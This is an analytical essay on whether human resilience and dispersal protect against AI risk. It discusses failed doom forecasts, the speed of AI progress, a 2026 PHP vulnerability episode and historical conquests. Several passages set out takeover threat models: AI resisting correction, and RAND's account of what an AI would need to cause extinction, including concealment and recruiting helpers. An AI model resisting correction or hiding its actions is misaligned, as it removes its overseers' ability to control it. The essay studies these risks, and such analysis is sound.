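Slow, widespread harms from AI would resemble ozone loss more than road deaths. If AI gradually weakened people's ability to think for themselves or govern themselves, for example, there might be no single accident to investigate. People would need a good theory of the danger and a way to measure it, as chemists did for ozone depletion.

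An irreversible AI takeover would not fit the pattern of learning from a failure and recovering, because by the time everyone agreed it had happened, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. This weakens Yann LeCun's comparison between AI and jet engines, since engineers could still redesign jets after a crash.

Small failures might still provide a warning. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did limited damage, and developers could study them afterwards. A defender of the resilience argument can reasonably expect more incidents like these before anything worse, each giving developers a chance to improve the safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. Fixing a weak system's faults may do little for a stronger system with different faults, just as experience with spinning machines did not prepare people for the power loom. Engineers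 in other fields face the same problem, but they can usually try again after a failure.

### Have warnings of doom always been wrong?

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, argues from past predictions rather than past disasters. He compares warnings about AI to religious prophecy. In both, a being of enormous power may arrive soon, and people will enjoy something like heaven if they prepare and suffer ruin if they don't. The many previous claims of this kind have all been wrong, so Briggs gives the new one almost no weight. He accepts that people with specific reasons to fear AI may reasonably disagree.

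Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) extends the argument to secular predictions. People have at various times expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has. Palladium grants that each prediction had its own reasoning. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further, arguing that since the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero".

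A starting estimate of exactly zero for extinction risk can't be right, because no evidence could ever raise it. Every extinct species also had a base rate of zero until it died out. A very low starting estimate is easier to defend, and the survival record of *Homo sapiens* supports one for natural dangers.

Briggs's argument is stronger as a point about reasoning. Intelligent people have often been persuaded by arguments that a catastrophe was coming, and been wrong. So the persuasiveness of an argument for doom is weaker evidence than it seems, especially for someone who can't check each step.

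But if a warning is unreliable, we should ignore it rather than believe the opposite. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5%, raises it to 20% after listening to some alarmed experts, and then learns that such experts do no better than chance. They should go back to 5%, and they would need a separate argument to go lower.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions two other replies critics can make: that the case for danger from AI may be better than older cases for doom, and that failed religious prophecies may be weak evidence about scientific predictions. Physicists who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming had better grounds than religious prophets, and they were right. The distinction between religious and scientific predictions can also count against AI risk. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that predictions about AI resemble Christian prophecy while those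 about climate change do not, so climate scientists deserve more trust. In both cases, the disagreement is about how good the evidence behind each forecast is, and counting past failures can't settle that.

In a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Briggs maintains that the resemblance between AI risk and prophecy is at least "an exceptional coincidence". Jason Wagner offers another possible explanation, which Briggs calls underrated. AI risk might be real but so strange that people fall back on familiar stories to describe it. If so, the resemblance would be very weak evidence about the risk itself.

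Many warnings have also been correct. *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) is Scott Alexander's response to people who cite past panics about things like coffee. He points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Using false alarms as evidence would require showing that they are more common than ignored dangers, and a few hand-picked examples can't show that. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Some people who fear AI cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One mistaken denial shows little about whether superintelligence is possible.

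Other warnings looked wrong later because people acted on them. If governments had ignored Rowland and Molina, far more of the ozone layer would have disappeared. Because governments acted, the warning can now look like a false alarm. A forecast of what will happen "unless we act" has not failed if people acted. Anyone could use this to excuse a failed prediction, though, so forecasters should have to show what the action changed. For ozone, scientists can measure the chemicals and model what would have happened without the treaty. Nuclear war is harder to judge, since the near misses suggest that both skill and luck prevented it.

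Finally, nobody can ever see a forecast of human extinction come true, so even good forecasters of extinction can have only failures on their record. By contrast, a weather forecaster who predicts rain a hundred times and is wrong every time must be bad at the job, because a good one would have been right on some of those days.

The failed forecasts are still some evidence, for the same reason that survival is. If people had made 50 serious and independent forecasts of extinction, each with a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 1% chance of coming true, the chance of survival would have been 61%, so the record doesn't rule out a risk that would be worth a great deal of effort to prevent. A better test of the forecasters would be their predictions about smaller and earlier events, which can come true while people are still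 alive to observe them.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

All of these comparisons assume that AI is a technology like the others. Some people think AI is more like a new kind of agent that pursues its own aims. The distinction matters because societies usually recovered from new tools, but many did not recover from contact with more powerful rivals. The Aztec empire, for example, fell within about two years of the Spanish landing in 1519.

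The first argument for calling AI a tool is that people control it. They build AI systems, pay for their electricity, decide what the systems may connect to and can be liable for the damage the systems do. Autopilots and automatic trading programs also operate without constant supervision, and people have managed them by limiting their powers and adding ways to shut them off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", think people can keep control of it in similar ways. On this view, AI will do harm mainly when people misuse it or deploy it carelessly, which are familiar problems that laws and institutions already exist to deal with.

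However, a tool does not try to prevent its own repair. A car with faulty brakes will not hide the fault from a mechanic or drive away when the manufacturer recalls it. Advanced AI might do the equivalent, if Cappelen and colleagues are right that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist control. Developers also train AI and then test it to find out what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule as they would for an autopilot. Even if AI could remain a tool, businesses have a reason to make it more independent, since an assistant that stops for permission at every step saves them less time.

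Some critics think neither comparison can be used to estimate the risk from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that existential risk from AI has no reference class, so estimates based on past cases are unreliable. This objection is usually made to high estimates, but it applies equally to low ones, so someone who accepts it can't cite power looms and cars as evidence that the risk is low.

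Freitas Groff (2023) tried the comparisons anyway, to see what they imply before considering more detailed arguments about AI. Depending on how one combines and interprets the reference classes, the starting estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For disempowerment, in which AI gains control over the resources that people now control, the range is 5% to 60%. On these figures, history is more reassuring about extinction than about disempowerment.

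Whether people can still correct an AI system after it fails matters more than what the system is called. If its operators can reliably inspect, stop and retrain it, the system is enough like a car for the history of road safety to be relevant, even if it plans for weeks at a time. If it could evade those corrections, that history would not apply, even if everyone still called it a tool. Developers can correct most of today's systems by withdrawing or retraining a model that misbehaves, but the same company's next model could evade correction.

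## Can societies adapt if change comes much faster?

Societies can adapt to much faster change only if they also recover much faster, and so far they seem able to do that for only some kinds of damage. Withdrawing a faulty AI model, retraining a workforce and passing a law all take time. The third objection to the resilience argument is that the next shock may arrive before people have dealt with the last one.

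The objection is that resilience depends on how long a society needs to recover compared with the time between shocks. If shocks come often enough, a society could fail even if each one is no worse than those it has recovered from before.

### Recovery time and the time between shocks

A toy model shows how much this ratio can matter. Suppose each shock removes 30% of a society's capacity to feed, govern and protect itself. The society then closes the gap to full capacity with a time constant of 50 years, so about 37% of the gap remains after 50 years and 14% after 100. These figures are invented, but they would let a society make up nearly all of a loss in two centuries, about as long as western European cities took to recover from the Black Death.

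If shocks arrive every T years, the share of the gap that remains when the next one hits is q = e^(−T/50). Call the capacity just before a shock C. Just after the shock it is 0.7C, which leaves a gap of 1 − 0.7C. For the cycle to repeat, that gap must shrink to 1 − C by the next shock, so 1 − C = q(1 − 0.7C). Solving for C gives:

C = (1 − q) / (1 − 0.7q)

| Years between shocks | Capacity just before each shock | Capacity just after |
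|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 67% |
| 50 | 85% | 60% |
| 25 | 68% | 48% |
| 10 | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 26% | 18% |

When shocks come a century apart, the society recovers almost fully before each one. When they come ten years apart, it closes less than a fifth of the gap to full capacity before the next one, and settles at about 42% of that capacity.

Capacity never reaches zero in this model, so speed alone doesn't cause extinction. But a real society might have a threshold below which it can't recover. If the threshold were 35%, a society that started at full capacity and suffered a shock every ten years would survive the first four shocks and fall below the threshold at the fifth. If the shocks came a century apart, it would survive all five.

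The model does not include learning. Riris and colleagues found that populations that suffered downturns more often lost less each time and regained more. If practice cut the loss from 30% to 10% per shock, the society with ten years between shocks would settle at 69% instead of 42%. However, the median downturn in their data lasted 98 years, long enough for several generations to learn from it. Practice probably also helps less when each shock is of a new kind.

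Only the ratio between the time between shocks and the recovery time constant matters, so a society with ten years between shocks and a time constant of five years would be back at 96%. The objection therefore holds only if AI brings shocks much closer together and recovery doesn't speed up to match.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a detailed case for the first claim. They think it more likely than not that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The decade would start soon after AI systems could collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, and MacAskill and Moorhouse considered it likely that AI would reach that point within twenty years.

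Their argument starts by comparing the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4% a year, with AI research effort, which they estimate was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025. The estimate multiplies three yearly gains: the computing power used to train the leading models grew 4.5-fold, better algorithms made that power three times as effective, and the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold. (They round the product of the first two down to ten.) This growth hardly affects total research while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

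More research effort does not produce proportionally more progress. People make the easy discoveries first, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard economic model, in which S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

To make progress ten times as fast straight away, research effort (S) must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Discoveries then get harder as A rises, so research effort must also keep growing by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, research effort must rise to about 620 times its starting level.

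MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast far exceeds this. They expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, even if companies could no longer make training runs any larger. In the model, that growth would produce more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, which is the weak point in the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement to a 10,000-fold increase to allow for this. They argue that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while mathematics and computer science could advance without laboratories. But a footnote describes an alternative model, based on a point by the economist Phil Trammell. In that model, extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel,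 and a ten million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before discoveries get harder. They accept that the case is then no longer clear. Their forecast therefore depends much more on how much of research consists of waiting for results than on exactly how fast AI improves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a stronger case about why institutions would struggle to keep up. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. Since people can't think ten times as fast, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at normal speed but being awake for only an hour and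 forty minutes a day.

Procedures can be as slow as people. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

Faster progress would not necessarily bring more shocks. Many inventions would help people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. But if the same share of inventions caused shocks as now, ten times as many inventions per year would mean a tenth of the time between shocks. In the toy model, that is the difference between 96% and 42%.

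### Why new technology spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to take decades. After a new AI method is invented, they argue, companies must develop useful products and people must change how they work in order to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think these later steps have their own speed limits, so the effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

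Electricity is one of their precedents. Its benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

They see a similar pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence of how adoption begins than of how far it has gone.

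Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed, whereas the game-playing system AlphaZero could learn from millions of failures in a few hours.

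All this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, but it has two important gaps. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed to the first in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asks whether AI is normal. He agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without first redesigning a factory. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

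The other gap is AI research itself, since an AI company can use a new model in its own work immediately. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the "AI as normal technology" framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

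Slow adoption can also delay defences. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new diagnostic tool may be just as slow to replace insecure software. MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right that invention will be fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that institutions change slowly. Societies would then be less resilient, because new dangers would appear faster than institutions adopted protections against them.

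### Is AI progress speeding up?

The evidence from 2026 does not settle how fast AI will improve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

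The two statements are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" covers any help that AI gives in building its successor, as it does in The News International's account. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The whole project would then take 70% as long as before, which would be very useful to the company but far short of a tenfold acceleration. The Google report is probably the better guide to the overall pace because it assessed that question directly, but its assessment could quickly become outdated if AI takes over the remaining steps.

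Tests of whole research projects also suggest that important steps remain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. They contrast this with AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. In November they founded STABL, a research organisation that plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

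Cost matters as well as the pace of research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making powerful AI easier to build. If the cost of a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. Firms would still have to redesign factories and win regulators' approval, so cheaper AI wouldn't undermine their case for slow adoption. But it would remove one of the few obstacles that attackers face, and it would shorten the time in which only a handful of rich organisations could afford a dangerous capability. Defenders would benefit too, if they were ready to use the cheaper AI.

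### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, website owners had to race attackers to fix two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Security researchers found them while using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP's code.

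The researchers reported the flaws so that PHP's developers could fix them, but others learned of them early. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes were ready. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. Someone also published a working method of attack that week. When the fixes came out on 21 October, security agencies told operators to install them at once or take their systems offline, according to Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

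Many operators weren't ready. According to InfoQ, they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell if it had worked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *PHP releases emergency fixes* that operators of some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them.

The repair process held up. PHP's developers released fixes for four versions of the language at once, only days after the attempt Amazon recorded. Some sites may still have been breached, since operators may not have noticed a careful intruder. The relief was brief, because on 26 October *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported another major flaw, for which there would be no emergency fix.

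Several things probably helped. Defenders found the flaws and were already working on a repair when the news leaked. Once the repair was written, every operator could copy it for free. Websites could also restrict access for a while and reopen without lasting harm. Few other kinds of damage are so easy to undo. A destroyed power station has to be physically rebuilt, and a hospital can't send its patients away for a week while it checks which machines are safe.

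A few days can make a large difference to how many sites are exposed when an attack is ready. Suppose half of all vulnerable sites install a fix in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and so on. If attackers need 30 days to develop a working attack, about 5% of the sites are still exposed when they succeed, compared with 91% if they need one day. With PHP, a working attack was public before the fix, so nearly every vulnerable site was exposed at first.

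Even if AI agents only made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, they could make delays in improving security more dangerous. Good security practice might still stop most of these attacks, but organisations that were slow to adopt it would have less time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers exploited them.

### Proposals for faster adaptation

Societies can reduce the delay by preparing before the danger arrives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) proposes a three-step cycle. First, people identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens. Next, they look for possible responses and compare them. Finally, they put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work. The paper defines resilience as society's capacity to keep running this cycle.

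They expect it to be especially hard with AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and its uses may cause harm indirectly. The speed of the cycle matters as much as its quality. If each round takes two years and a serious new risk appears every six months, four new risks will have appeared by the time officials finish each round.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how prepared a society is. Researchers would choose an outcome, such as resilience to a particular shock, then identify the capacities that should produce it and design indicators for those capacities. Good indicators could reveal a decline before a disaster did. Before 2008, for example, banks' reserves were shrinking, but few failures had exposed the weakness. An index of resilience to advanced AI would be hard to validate, because there are no past cases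 to check it against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want resilience to be the main policy for catastrophic AI risks. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and a single leak could defeat the limits.

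In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan add that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But a few months could be valuable. In the website fix example, a month's head start for defenders reduces the share of exposed sites from nearly all to 5%. Restrictions and resilience could work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

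Some measures that would spread defences widely, such as releasing powerful models openly, could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and better planning can't remove this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge it and still recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while being ready to change course. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger could reasonably choose differently.

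Governments have done little to build resilience so far. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected part of the response to AI. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that one reason is that resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and cooperate, while restricting a few companies can take a single executive order.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation offers governments and companies a more selfish reason to act. He argues that countries and firms should compete for the net benefit of AI, after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption. A country that gains 70 units a year from AI and loses 20 to accidents does better than one that gains 100 and loses 60, even if it adopted AI later.

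Jackson expects accidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and have little slack between them. In such systems, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. AI agents add speed and more connections to systems that already have this problem. Companies are also adopting agents before they have learned to manage them. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI, almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had mature rules for governing them.

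He suggests action by individuals, firms and every level of government, modelled on civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after 2001. Most of the accidents he has in mind would cost millions or billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe. Preparing for them is still worthwhile, and it could leave society better able to cope with something worse. But spare capacity costs money every year, and the disaster it guards against may never come, so a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to cut it.

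### Can AI speed up recovery too?

AI could speed up defence as well as attack, and it already does in software, where AI models helped researchers find the PHP flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools were far better than unaided people at finding software flaws long before language models. They add that making these tools freely available mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems and have deeper access to them. They admit that the transition was painful, since for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline.

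AI might do the same for other kinds of recovery by designing vaccines, rerouting supplies after a disaster or helping officials draft better laws. In the toy model, a tenfold increase in shocks would leave society no worse off if AI also made every part of recovery ten times as fast.

AI probably won't be able to speed up some parts of recovery. Suppose it speeds up four fifths of the work tenfold but can't speed up the rest. The 50-year time constant falls to 14 years, and with ten years between shocks the society settles at about 78% of full capacity. If AI can speed up only one fifth of the work, the time constant falls only to 41 years and capacity settles at about 48%, hardly better than with no help. The benefit depends mainly on the slow steps, such as clinical trials, elections, construction and winning people's trust.

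People can speed up some of those steps. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for instance, whether regulators could make drug trials faster and more efficient. A government can also agree in advance who may authorise an emergency measure and when it must end, which saves time without requiring anyone to think faster.

The order of developments matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some dangers may arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to help with them. A model that could design a vaccine in a day would be little use against an epidemic that began a year before the model existed. Even if the model came in time, people would still have to manufacture the vaccine, test it and persuade one another to take it.

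## What changes when the threat can plan and respond?

The fourth objection to the resilience argument is that advanced AI could be an adversary, meaning a threat that chooses its actions in light of its target's defences. Being numerous and scattered protects people much less against an adversary, because it can go after the survivors. A virus may evolve to evade a vaccine, but it doesn't study the vaccine in advance or search for the villages it missed.

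### A thousand refuges

A hazard that doesn't choose its targets usually leaves someone alive, because it hits some places less hard and then stops. Suppose a catastrophe leaves people in 1,000 refuges, such as islands and mountain valleys, and each refuge has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

If an adversary hunts for the refuges and raises each one's chance of dying out to 99.99%, the chance that all 1,000 die out becomes 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

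| Chance that each refuge dies out | Average number that survive | Chance that all 1,000 die out |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The difference matters little to the people in any one refuge, who would probably die either way, but it takes the species from almost certain survival to probable extinction. At the highest failure rate, it would take about 100,000 refuges to bring the chance of extinction back down to 0.004%.

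An adversary can also keep attacking, whereas past epidemics and droughts ended. If it had a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying any given refuge, about 600 of the 1,000 would remain after ten years, but only about six after a century. After two centuries, there would be a 97% chance that none remained. Survivors could prevent this decline by founding new refuges faster than they lost old ones. But refuges that send one another settlers, food and seed are easier to find, and those that hide have to manage without that help.

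These invented figures show how much a forecast can depend on whether anything pursues the survivors, not that an AI could or would hunt people down. Grilo, for example, used judgments about wars and pandemics to estimate a chance of about 39% that a loss of more than 95% of humanity would end in extinction. If pursuit raised that chance to 90%, his overall estimate of extinction from AI would rise from 2.8% to 6.5%, and the survivors' resilience would reduce the risk by only a tenth instead of more than half.

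### Why past attacks can mislead

Terrorism researchers have already argued about how to estimate risk from an opponent who reacts. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Engineers developed this kind of analysis for systems such as nuclear reactors, which don't change their behaviour when someone assesses them.

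Their clearest example uses invented records of two types of attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. Attack A seems four times as likely to succeed overall only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore strengthen the defences against attack A. If the new defences push everyone towards attack B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

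A record of attacks by AI systems could mislead in a similar way. If weak systems made nearly all the attempts so far, a low success rate would be little evidence of how well the same defences would work against a strong system.

Long periods without an attack can also mislead. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, so the defender sees a long stretch with no attacks, followed by one that will probably succeed. If the most likely attacker is one who would have waited, forty years without an attack is much weaker evidence of low risk than forty years without an earthquake.

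An attacker may even use the defender's own published estimates, which can make those estimates wrong. In another example, experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reasons that the defender has prepared for the first two and that the last two probably wouldn't work, and so picks the third.

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who held that estimating the odds of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the odds of a flood, since both depend on what the estimator knows. One could ask analysts to allow for what terrorists know, but Brown and Cox replied in a later exchange that this may be worse than useless when the attackers know things the analysts don't. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because a rough guess about an opponent's knowledge can still be better than ignoring it. But the resilience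 argument usually does ignore it, by treating a possible opponent like a plague or a famine.

Resilience is no less valuable against a threat that can plan and respond. Suppose attack B on one city has a 60% chance of working, attack A on another has a 30% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would save 900,000 of them there, or both lightly, which would save 800,000 in either city. If the attacker always chose attack B, heavily protecting the city it targets would save the most lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether attack B will work, and switches to attack A when it won't, heavy protection of that city saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection of both saves 576,000. Brown and Cox therefore want governments to spend less effort predicting where an attack will come and more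 on making infrastructure able to withstand and recover from many kinds of attack. They also point out that defenders can deter an opponent, unlike a flood, by showing that an attack would fail.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

The most direct test of whether human numbers and dispersal would be enough to prevent extinction is RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

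Vermeer recounts the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team considered three scenarios:

- Nuclear war. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with the world's nuclear weapons. The destruction would be immense, but some people would probably survive and could repopulate the planet.
- Engineered disease. They could not rule out extinction. Even a plague that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach those communities afterwards.
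- Deliberate overheating of the planet. They concluded that this could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The hypothesis did not fully hold up, though extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident in these scenarios. As in the refuge calculation, extinction in the disease scenario depends on what happens to the isolated groups that remain after the disease kills most people.

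The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. Dispersal defends against only some of them.

| What the AI would need | Does dispersal help? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, because where people live doesn't affect what the AI is trying to do |
| Control over key physical systems | Partly, because the AI would have to reach more places |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Hardly, because a few well-placed helpers might be enough |
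| The ability to keep operating without people | Yes, because scattered survivors might outlast the machines |

Dispersal is therefore most useful against an AI that depends on people to maintain its hardware. If that hardware fails once the engineers are dead, nothing can pursue the survivors in the remaining refuges, and their odds are roughly those they would have after a natural disaster. But survivors have only distance and concealment to protect them if robots can do the maintenance.

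The four capabilities aren't independent. A company that built robots able to run a power station without staff would be supplying the fourth capability and much of the second. So if each capability had a 10% chance of existing, the chance of all four would be higher than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the probabilities. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

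The study looked at three methods, but a capable adversary could use others. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team acknowledged that an adversary might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction is also a very high threshold, since a conqueror who wants control seldom needs to kill everyone. An AI could permanently disempower people without any of the abilities needed to hunt down the last of them.

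Vermeer doesn't think the possibility of extinction justifies halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. Most of these measures would leave any adversary, human or artificial, with fewer means of attack.

### The Spanish in the Americas

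Small groups have rarely overpowered much larger populations, and the Spanish conquests are among the most extreme cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and faced an empire of several million people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

Technology is one explanation, but it was not enough on its own to win the war in Mexico. The Spaniards had steel weapons, armour, guns and horses, which their opponents lacked. Yet in June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men.

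Local allies were at least as important. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples who hated Aztec rule supplied food, porters and most of the soldiers. When Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards were fighting alongside tens of thousands of allies. Pizarro likewise recruited people from the losing side of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, which had ended just before he arrived.

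Disease is a third explanation. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor. Over the following century or so, the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90%, mostly because of disease. Historians disagree about how to weigh these causes, partly because each made the others worse. For example, an epidemic that kills a ruler can start a civil war in which people look for allies.

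Whether the conquered peoples recovered depends on what counts as recovery. Their populations survived, and Mexico now has more than 130 million people. Millions of people still speak Nahuatl or Quechua, the main languages of the Aztec and Inca empires. But the conquered peoples permanently lost their states and much of their knowledge. Only four Maya books from before the conquest are known to survive, because Spanish priests burned so many, and nobody can fully read the knotted cords on which the Inca kept their records.

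The parallel with AI is loose. The Aztecs could not reach Spain, whereas the owners of the computers that run AI systems can switch them off. The Aztecs also had no chance to test the Spaniards or influence their aims before the Spaniards landed. And an AI would have no equivalent of smallpox unless it or someone else made one. The closest similarity is that an AI might also win help from people who expected to gain from it. If most people already used it every day, it might find such allies more easily than Cortés did.

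The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions are less well known. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Someone who studied only Cortés and Pizarro would overestimate how often a few hundred well-armed strangers could bring down a society.

### Neanderthals, sloths and sea cows

A rival could be dangerous without wanting to destroy people. The Neanderthals lived in scattered groups from Portugal to Siberia and died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. There is no evidence that anyone planned their extinction.

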